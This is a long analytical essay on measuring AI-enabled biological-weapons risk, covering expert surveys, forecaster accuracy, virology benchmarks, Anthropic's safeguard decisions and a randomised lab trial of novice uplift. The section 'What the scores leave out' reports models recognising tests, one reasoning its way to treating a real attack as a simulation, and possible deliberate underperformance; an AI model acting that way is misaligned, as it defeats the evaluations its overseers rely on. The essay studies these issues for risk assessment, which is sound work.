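This result depends on a disputed assumption about motive. Righetti assumes PhDs are ten times as likely as graduates to attempt an attack, because they are more aware of the option and can expect to succeed. He also cites Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher whom investigators suspected of the 2001 letter attacks. Amodei argues the opposite, that people with such training have too much to lose. If PhDs were no more willing than graduates, Righetti's estimate of today's risk would fall by about two-thirds, but AI's help to novices would multiply the risk by about 19 instead of seven.

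### Surveys of experts

Risk can also be estimated by surveying people. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the 2028 chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. That rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, or to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

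These conditional estimates are hard to reconcile. A model that has taught half of all novices to make a virus should be more alarming than one that has done well on a test, but the experts gave the first a slightly lower risk estimate. The gap is small enough to be noise, which suggests that differences of this size are unreliable.

The experts also misjudged the timing. Most expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, yet the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then implied a 1.5 per cent risk for 2028. But when the institute put a similar question to 77 forecasters later that year, the median answer was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two panels differed, but it is a reason to doubt that people's answers to "what if" questions predict what they will believe when the condition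 comes true.

The survey's sample is another weakness. The forum essay *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* reports that the organisers invited about 1,500 experts and only 3 per cent finished the survey, which they could expect to take 5 to 15 hours. People who give up that much time may be more worried than their colleagues, though nobody knows by how much. The survey is also not independent support for Righetti's model, because he helped write the survey and used its answers as evidence for his inputs.

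A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced much higher estimates. Its 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can revise their own. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations took no further precautions. For weapons and cyberattacks, which form a single category, the estimate stayed above 10 per cent even with practical safeguards in place.

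A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2 per cent a year, roughly seven times the 0.3 per cent that biology experts gave, but the two figures measure different things. The Delphi study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. The study also reports averages, which a minority of very high estimates can pull up, whereas the biology survey reports medians.

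The panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, even with safeguards. If the risks were independent, that would mean at least a 71 per cent chance of one or more catastrophes by late 2030. The risks overlap, so the panel's estimates do not imply that figure, but the panel may have been reluctant to give any risk a very low probability. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The study is better evidence that experts rank weapons and cyberattacks among the worst AI risks than that the chance of a catastrophe exceeds 10 per cent.

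### Testing the forecasters

One part of the chain now has a result to compare with the forecasts. While Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

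| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast of 27 per cent was badly wrong. With about 77 people in the AI group, a true success rate of 27 per cent would almost never produce a result as low as 5.2 per cent. The forecast of 12 per cent for the other group was also too high, but chance could more easily explain the gap, since a true rate of 12 per cent would produce a result as low as 6.6 per cent about one time in ten. The evidence on uplift is less clear. The two median forecasts imply that AI would roughly double the success rate, which falls within the range of 0.69 to 2.4 times that Active Site estimates for the true effect on an average novice.

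The virologists did worst, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups are noisy.

The trial therefore undermined the forecasters' view of what novices could do with AI in mid-2025. It did much less to test their view of the risk of attacks, which also depends on motive, secrecy and the behaviour of the virus. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The institute counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks in this figure.

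The forecasters who best predicted the trial also disagreed widely about outbreaks. In the first survey, the middle half of all forecasters' estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold spread. Among the 15 forecasters who best predicted the trial, the middle half ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent, a 72-fold spread.

Forecasters can err in either direction. The experts in the earlier survey underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, while the later group overestimated how much AI would help novices in the lab. Both errors are consistent with assuming that test scores and practical help rise together. Anyone who makes that assumption could overestimate or underestimate the risk of attacks.

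### Whether policy should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Like the Cosmos Institute, they object that there is no record of similar events to calculate from. They add that there is no tested theory, such as the physics astronomers use to predict asteroid strikes, so an estimate has to rest on personal judgement. Putting a number on that judgement can make a guess look like a measurement. Forecasters may have good records on elections or wars, but no one can show skill at predicting events that happen so rarely.

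The argument is weaker against estimates of misuse, because there is evidence for some steps in the chain. Past pandemics show how deadly an epidemic can be, and laboratory trials can measure what novices achieve. But the argument applies almost fully to the chance that someone will try to start an epidemic, and that input affects the final answer as much as any other. Righetti accepts some of the criticism. He cites Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that forecasters should explain how they reached their figures, and he publishes a version of his model in which readers can enter their own.

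*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the main reply, using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch without a large statistical trial to support them. The paper argues that rough and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and unavoidable when doing nothing is itself one of the choices. A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to restrict AI models, and that decision implies a judgment about whether the risk is high enough to justify restrictions.

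This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore the risk until someone has measured it. It doesn't show that a precise-looking figure is better than a broad range, or that the estimates deserve equal trust. The paper also considers the worry that people could justify banning almost anything by imagining a terrible enough disaster, however unlikely. It answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. For misuse, the strength of that answer depends on how reliable the estimates are, and they range from a few thousandths of a per cent to more than 1 per cent a year.

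### When the model itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a different problem. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be false, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If A stands for the argument being sound, the chance of a catastrophe is:

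P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | A) × P(A) + P(catastrophe | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that Righetti's model is sound and the annual risk is 0.15 per cent, as he estimates, and a 10 per cent chance that the model is unsound and the annual risk is 2 per cent. The overall annual risk is then 0.15% × 0.9 + 2% × 0.1, or about 0.34 per cent. That is more than double Righetti's estimate, and about 60 per cent of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

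The problem grows as the calculated risk shrinks. If the model had given a risk of one in a million, the overall risk would still be about 0.2 per cent, and refining the model's inputs would hardly change it. Ord and colleagues illustrated the point with safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth.

Doubt about whether a model is sound tends to raise a low estimate, because it can add much more to the figure than it can take away. Even if an unsound model meant that there was no risk at all, the overall figure would fall only from 0.15 to 0.135 per cent. This gives people who expect a catastrophe an easy argument, but the 10 per cent and the 2 per cent are guesses too, and someone who chose larger numbers could reach almost any answer. The argument is more persuasive when critics identify a particular flaw and calculate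 its effect. For example, using 50 per cent instead of 26 per cent for graduates' success outside the laboratory raises Righetti's estimate of today's risk only from 0.15 to about 0.18 per cent, whereas a tenfold error about willingness to try would change it tenfold.

### What would make an estimate checkable

Waiting to see whether the annual risk is 0.15 or 1 per cent would take centuries, but forecasters can predict earlier steps, as those surveyed by Parry and colleagues did. Their median forecast is that 7 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the laboratory trial in 2026 with newer models. For a repeat in 2030, the median is 11 per cent, and the middle half of the forecasts runs from 8 to 15 per cent. The forecasters also said in advance how a surprising result would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5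 per cent without it, their median estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Such a result would count against their forecasts of progress, and observers could check whether they then revised their risk estimates as they said they would.

Researchers could test other inputs in the same way. Forecasters could predict how many DNA suppliers would refuse the order in the MIT study, and authorised teams could then repeat the study. Governments could check estimates of how many people try to obtain biological weapons against non-public police and intelligence files.

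A decisive estimate would include a dated prediction for each step and specify the result that would prove it wrong. It would come from forecasters with a long record on similar questions, whose 10 per cent predictions had come true about one time in ten. A separate group that built its own model without seeing the first group's numbers would also have to reach a similar estimate. Even then, the chance that someone tries to start an epidemic would remain the weakest input, because so few people are known to have tried.

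## Tests of what models know

A model's knowledge of viruses is among the easiest parts of the risk to measure, while the willingness of potential attackers may be the hardest. Anyone with access to a new model can give it the questions that earlier models answered and compare the scores. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the biological tests of eight AI developers for the research group Epoch AI. Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring models, made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

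### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. A question might include a photograph of cells and a description of how a student treated them, and the model must choose which of several explanations fits the disappointing result. The two groups aimed for questions that matter in practice and that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Many require tacit knowledge.

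As a baseline for the models, SecureBio gave questions to virologists in their own specialities, who averaged 22.1 per cent with access to the internet. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of these virologists. Even the best models of late 2026 get about four in ten questions wrong.

The newest scores come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and from SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

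| | VCT score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 58% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 61% | SecureBio |

The gaps between the models' scores mean little. Anthropic had recently updated the software that runs the test, and under the old version the order of two models was reversed, with Opus 5 scoring 59 per cent and Mythos 5 scoring 56. The gap between the models and the experts is far too large for the software change to explain.

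A high score can also come from shortcuts, such as choosing the longest option when right answers tend to be longer. SecureBio's second version of the test makes shortcuts harder, and GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61 per cent on that version, so shortcuts probably explain little of its result. The experts' poor scores are harder to explain. The questions may be very hard, or some of the official answers may reflect habits that other competent virologists would dispute.

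Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than the other two benchmarks that companies used most. One of these, LAB-Bench, includes a set of questions in which the model has to find an error inserted into a published laboratory procedure, but an attacker could download the correct procedure. The other, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, was meant for research on making models forget hazardous information. Ho and Berg compare many of its questions to a science quiz.

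### The rule-out argument

In early 2023 most models scored below human experts on biology benchmarks. Companies could then argue that a model was safe enough because tests showed it lacked a dangerous ability, which is known as the rule-out argument. If a model has to understand virology to guide a novice through making a virus, a model that fails a virology test can't provide that guidance. But a model that passes may still be unable to provide it, because the novice also needs other things.

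The test can be less informative when a model outscores the experts. Suppose that 95 per cent of models able to give a novice serious help would outscore them, but only 20 per cent of models unable to give it would. A score below the experts' then favours "unable" by a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16 to 1, while a score above theirs favours "able" by 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or about 5 to 1.

Now suppose models in general improve until 90 per cent of those unable to help a novice also outscore the experts. These models know plenty of virology, but their users fail for other reasons. A high score now favours the model being able to help by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06 to 1, which is almost no evidence. The numbers are invented, but Ho and Berg reach the same conclusion in words. They say a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good score is "highly ambiguous".

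A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to answer correctly. Models often refuse questions about dangerous viruses, and counting refusals as wrong answers would make a knowledgeable model look ignorant. Anthropic therefore runs some of its tests on a version without the usual safeguards, and SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores. This is the right way to measure knowledge, but it does not measure how much help a member of the public would get.

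### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4, calling the step precautionary and provisional. Anthropic did not claim that the model had this ability, but said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

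Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model covered the VCT, longer virology tasks, questions about biological weapons, probing by experts and a trial in which volunteers planned how to acquire a weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) later reported that within a year Claude had gone from scoring below the experts on the VCT to scoring comfortably above them.

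Anthropic had set thresholds for some of these results, but outsiders could not tell what the thresholds meant. In the planning trial, Anthropic measured uplift as a multiple of the internet group's score, which was 25 per cent. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times would therefore be a score of about 63 per cent. Ho and Berg pointed out that a threshold of five times would require a score of 125 per cent, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100. Anthropic didn't say whether it does. If it does, no result could have reached that threshold, and the test could not have shown danger.

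The decision to give Opus 4 stronger protections moved the burden of proof. Under the new rule, a company has to add safeguards unless someone proves that the model is safe, rather than only when someone proves that it is dangerous. The two rules lead to different protections only when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was for Opus 4. The decision was therefore not itself evidence of uplift, and a commentator who cites it as proof that Claude can help terrorists has misread it.

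Once the burden of proof has shifted, benchmarks can't easily shift it back, because new models seldom know less than old ones. That would take other evidence, such as repeated laboratory trials in which novices gained nothing. Meanwhile, the safeguards limit legitimate research. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* in August 2026 that its Fable 5 model passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, and was not yet usable for professional biology research. Ho and Berg thought the 2025 decision was largely justified, but test scores alone can't settle whether precaution is worth these limits on research.

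### Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy. According to *Section 2*, a summary of a later system card, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling abilities in or out and more on judging the overall risk. The company now publishes regular reports on all its models and safeguards together.

The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), covers two biological and chemical threat models. In one, individuals or small groups with limited resources use AI to obtain known weapons. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". In the other, moderately resourced attackers, perhaps with expert help, use AI to create new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic called this threat model inherently uncertain and rated the risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

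These ratings take safeguards into account, so a low rating doesn't mean the model is unable to help. They also include no numbers, which makes them as hard to refute as Amodei's "serious risk". By September, Anthropic was describing the risk from known weapons as "low, but still not negligible", dropping the earlier "very". The company still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic training, and treated the model as if it could.

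Anthropic no longer relies on its models' lack of knowledge to keep the first risk low, so its safeguards have to work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in filters it had introduced with Opus 4. Benchmarks cannot detect this kind of failure.

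For new weapons, Anthropic still uses a form of the rule-out argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026) of August updated the threshold. In the September system card, a model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short, for reasons that had little to do with benchmark scores. The model matched the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market on a test of designing RNA sequences and predicting their behaviour. But experts who worked with it found that it rarely produced new ideas and overlooked how errors build up over a long project. It also misreported some published findings. The biologists gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time.

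This is better evidence than a quiz, but it leaves more to judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the next model, released in November, was also below the threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have crossed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a dangerous model in advance. OpenAI has the same difficulty, as it has not yet decided what result would be concerning in a simulated laboratory project where GPT-6.2 Astra had to do several weeks' work without guidance. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the project.

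### Two readings of the evidence

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence on models of the GPT-4 generation and concluded that it did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. Studies that compared models with the internet had found no statistically significant uplift, though Anthropic had reported a "minor" uplift without full statistics. The review's strongest point was that nobody had tested whether better access to information made people more likely to complete the later steps of an attack, such as making a pathogen and releasing it. A company could therefore report higher scores without showing that an attack had become easier.

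Six months later, when models had outperformed the virologists, Ho and Berg agreed that the companies' tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to make a weapon. But they thought this was largely because the tests revealed so little, and that a lack of evidence of danger was no reason to be confident of safety. This is their best argument. The tests did cover a good part of the process, and sceptics had not shown that the remaining obstacles would stop everyone.

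Ho and Berg also found that outsiders often had to trust what companies said. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they tested for biological risk. Companies have a reason to test too little, because a worrying result can lead to delays and restrictions. Ho and Berg saw no security reason for hiding a scoring range.

The two analyses disagree less about the facts than about what to assume where evidence is missing. Peppin and colleagues asked whether the evidence supported the concern, while Ho and Berg asked whether the evidence was enough to dismiss it. Some of the earlier review is now out of date. It advised policymakers to focus on models built or tuned for biology, and noted that general models had trouble outperforming specialised ones. In 2026, however, Mythos 5.1 outperformed a basic application of a model trained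 specifically on proteins at predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. The review's argument about the later steps has held up better, since Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant benefit from models with far more knowledge than those of 2024.

### What the scores leave out

A written test can't measure whether someone has steady hands or can recognise a healthy cell culture by eye. Ho and Berg distinguish this physical skill from other tacit knowledge, such as unwritten tricks that a colleague or a model could explain. They suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of physical skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist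 who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work, but the work was in chemistry rather than biology, and one success doesn't show how many others failed.

Scores on short questions are also a poor guide to long projects. If a project involved five problems as hard as those in the VCT, a model that answers 58 per cent of such questions correctly would solve all five at the first attempt about 7 per cent of the time (0.58⁵). An average expert, who scores 22.1 per cent, would do so about once in 1,900 projects (0.221⁵). Yet virologists routinely grow viruses, because they meet easier problems, try again after mistakes and ask colleagues. The score is therefore not a success rate for laboratory work, and a model that scores nearly three times as high as a virologist is not therefore three times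 as good at making a virus.

Longer tests also have problems. Mythos 5.1 scored 81 and 87 per cent on two extended tasks that involved planning how to acquire a pathogen, above Anthropic's warning level of 80, but the tasks included no laboratory work. Another test involves designing DNA fragments that could get past suppliers' screening. Anthropic plans to drop it because the automatic marking may pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and reject some that would.

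In a benchmark, someone has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details and written a clear question. A novice has to do all of this without help, and then decide whether to believe the answer. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them into later steps. A model that is right six times out of ten is much more useful to someone who can spot the four wrong answers than to someone who can't. Its benchmark score is the same whoever uses it, but studies of novices answering questions with AI show that a user's score can differ from the model's.

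OpenAI has tried to make its questions more like real work. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. The company warned that existing benchmarks, which use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of everyday work.

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office to Anthropic, Mythos 5 correctly worked out that an action would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, although it was discussing misaligned behaviour rather than biology.

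Hidden knowledge matters less for the VCT than it once did, because a model that concealed some of what it knew and still scored 58 per cent would know even more than its score indicates. It matters more for new weapons, where Anthropic relies on the model's weaknesses, because a model that deliberately withheld its best ideas could appear to have none. Anthropic saw the version without safeguards refuse or underperform on a small fraction of tasks, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

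### Predicting results in a laboratory

A knowledge test would first need answers that come from experiments before it could predict laboratory results. OpenAI has made a start with Bio-Probe, which Turner describes. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results, and the model estimates the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis. The model can't have seen the answers in its training data, and the correct answers don't depend on expert opinion. But 21 results are too few. If OpenAI marked each answer right or wrong, a model that guessed at random would usually get 6 to 15 right.

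The test would also have to include users. Novices would receive raw observations with no hint of what had gone wrong, question the model themselves, and choose what to do next. Their decisions would count towards the score, with larger penalties for errors that would ruin weeks of work.

Even then, researchers would have to check the scores against practical work. They could give separate groups of novices models that score 20, 40 and 60 per cent on the test, and ask every group to complete the same harmless laboratory tasks. Before the trial, they would publish the success rate they expected in each group. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 15 per cent, they would need about 140 people per group, nearly as many as the 153 in Active Site's whole trial.

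If novices' success rose with the models' scores as predicted, and did so again with new models and new questions, a company could use the test to estimate, before releasing a model, how much it would help novices in the laboratory. If novices with the highest-scoring model did no better than novices with the lowest-scoring one, higher scores would be evidence only that the models know more.

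## Controlled trials with human participants

An uplift claim is about what people achieve with a model's help, so the direct way to test it is to compare people working with and without the model. The usual design comes from medicine. Researchers recruit volunteers with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to use either the internet and AI or the internet alone. If volunteers chose their own group, the more motivated ones might pick AI, which would make the model look more useful than it is. Random assignment spreads motivated people across both groups, so in a large trial, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the model.

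The judges should not know which group produced which result, because a judge who expects AI to help may score a borderline result from the AI group more generously. Researchers call this blinding. They can't blind the volunteers, who know whether they have a chatbot, and those without one may try less hard.

### The planning studies of 2024

In the first trials, participants wrote plans, which are cheap and safe to produce. RAND put its 45 participants into 15 teams and had experts rate each team's plan for an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, gives a p-value of 0.64 for the difference between teams with and without a language model. If the model had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time. In January 2024, OpenAI published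 a study of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Judges marked their answers out of 10. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither increase was statistically significant.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. RAND's teams used public versions that sometimes refused to help, while OpenAI gave its experts a version with fewer restrictions. RAND's teams wrote plans so flawed that they were extremely unlikely to succeed. A slightly better plan that would still fail adds little danger, and 15 teams were too few to detect a slight improvement.

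### The Active Site trial

In summer 2025, Active Site ran the test in a laboratory instead of on paper. It recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks.

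The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The other two tested basic measurement skills. The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions, and had them pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

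Two couriers collected the finished samples and mixed the groups together, so the scientists who judged the samples did not know who had used AI. Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began. After the trial ended, they lowered the pass mark for virus production because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original one. They made this change before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

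| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's) was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was significant either.

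Growing cells came closest to statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the AI group and 63 per cent of the internet group succeeded at it, a statistically significant difference. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. This is fairly good evidence that AI helped with cell culture. It is weaker than a single planned test would have provided, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks and counted participants in two ways, which made a significant result more likely to arise by chance.

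AI users also got further through the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed each step except the last step of assembling DNA. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task.

Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). These estimates suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

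The results also bear on the risk models that multiply the chances of separate steps. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and DNA assembly had completed the core sequence. If success at the two tasks had been independent, about 2 per cent of the internet group and 3 per cent of the AI group would have managed both. The actual shares were roughly two to three times as high, which suggests that the same able or persistent people tended to succeed at both.

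### What the null result rules out

The trial produced a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference between the groups. The strength of this evidence about AI depends on the trial's statistical power, its chance of producing a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. But the tasks were much harder than expected, so there were very few successes to compare.

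The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the smallest rise such a trial can detect reliably:

p₂ − p₁ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with AI, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Because the trial tested only for a benefit from AI, 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The figure 0.842 sets the power at 80 per cent. With p₁ at 6.6 per cent and groups of 76 and 77, the equation balances when p₂ is about 20 per cent. AI would therefore have had to roughly triple the success rate for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

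The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a success rate of 6.6 per cent to about 12.4 per cent. The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. It had four, and two more would have put it slightly ahead.

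The trial found no significant difference, but the confidence interval for the risk ratio includes 0.5, 1 and 2, so the result is compatible with AI having halved the success rate, left it unchanged or doubled it. The trial therefore does not prove that chatbots are useless to novices in a laboratory.

But the trial did rule out large effects, such as a tripling of the success rate, which lies outside the interval. The limit is tighter in percentage points. A standard 95 per cent interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better. Nobody could have promised such a tight limit before the trial, because the power calculation allowed a one-in-five chance of missing a 13-point benefit. The limit came out lower because the AI group did slightly worse.

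Seven points is less than the 10-point rise in science graduates' success at making influenza that Righetti assumed in his AI scenario. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers were mostly undergraduates and had two months rather than three. But their tasks were easier than making influenza, and models that couldn't add 10 points on easier tasks probably wouldn't have done so on harder ones. The trial is therefore good evidence that Righetti's AI scenario didn't hold for the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit, which could still matter if many people tried.

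### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't supply. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to see AI as less helpful, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

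Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) complicate this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later study of the participants' conversations and notebooks. They examined a part of the DNA task that people do entirely at a computer, deciding which pieces to join and by what method. The original analysis had recorded 56 AI users as choosing correctly, because the right pieces were among those they requested. Only 12 of the 56 finished the task, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

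But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks and found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The 12 who succeeded were 41 per cent of those 29 and 21 per cent of all 56. The models had often given wrong advice at this step, so some failures that looked like clumsiness were due to wrong information.

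If all 60 AI users who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the DNA task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Even with perfect choices, more than half of the 60 would have failed in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial should show more success at assembling DNA.

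Scientists at SecureBio with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026). They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, and that people's inexperience is a weak safeguard. The trial partly supports them. Experts had expected beginners to find cell culture hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. But fewer than one in five people in either group assembled the DNA or produced the virus, even with a fully equipped laboratory and two months to practise.

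### Novices at a computer

The benefit was much larger when novices worked only on a computer. In a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, 57 novices attempted eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to designing DNA with software. Zhang reported a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. The share rose about three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent.

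Participants averaged 5.1 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, above the experts' 22 per cent. On one of the DNA design tasks, the average score rose from 17 to 78 per cent with AI. Effects this large are easy to detect even with few participants.

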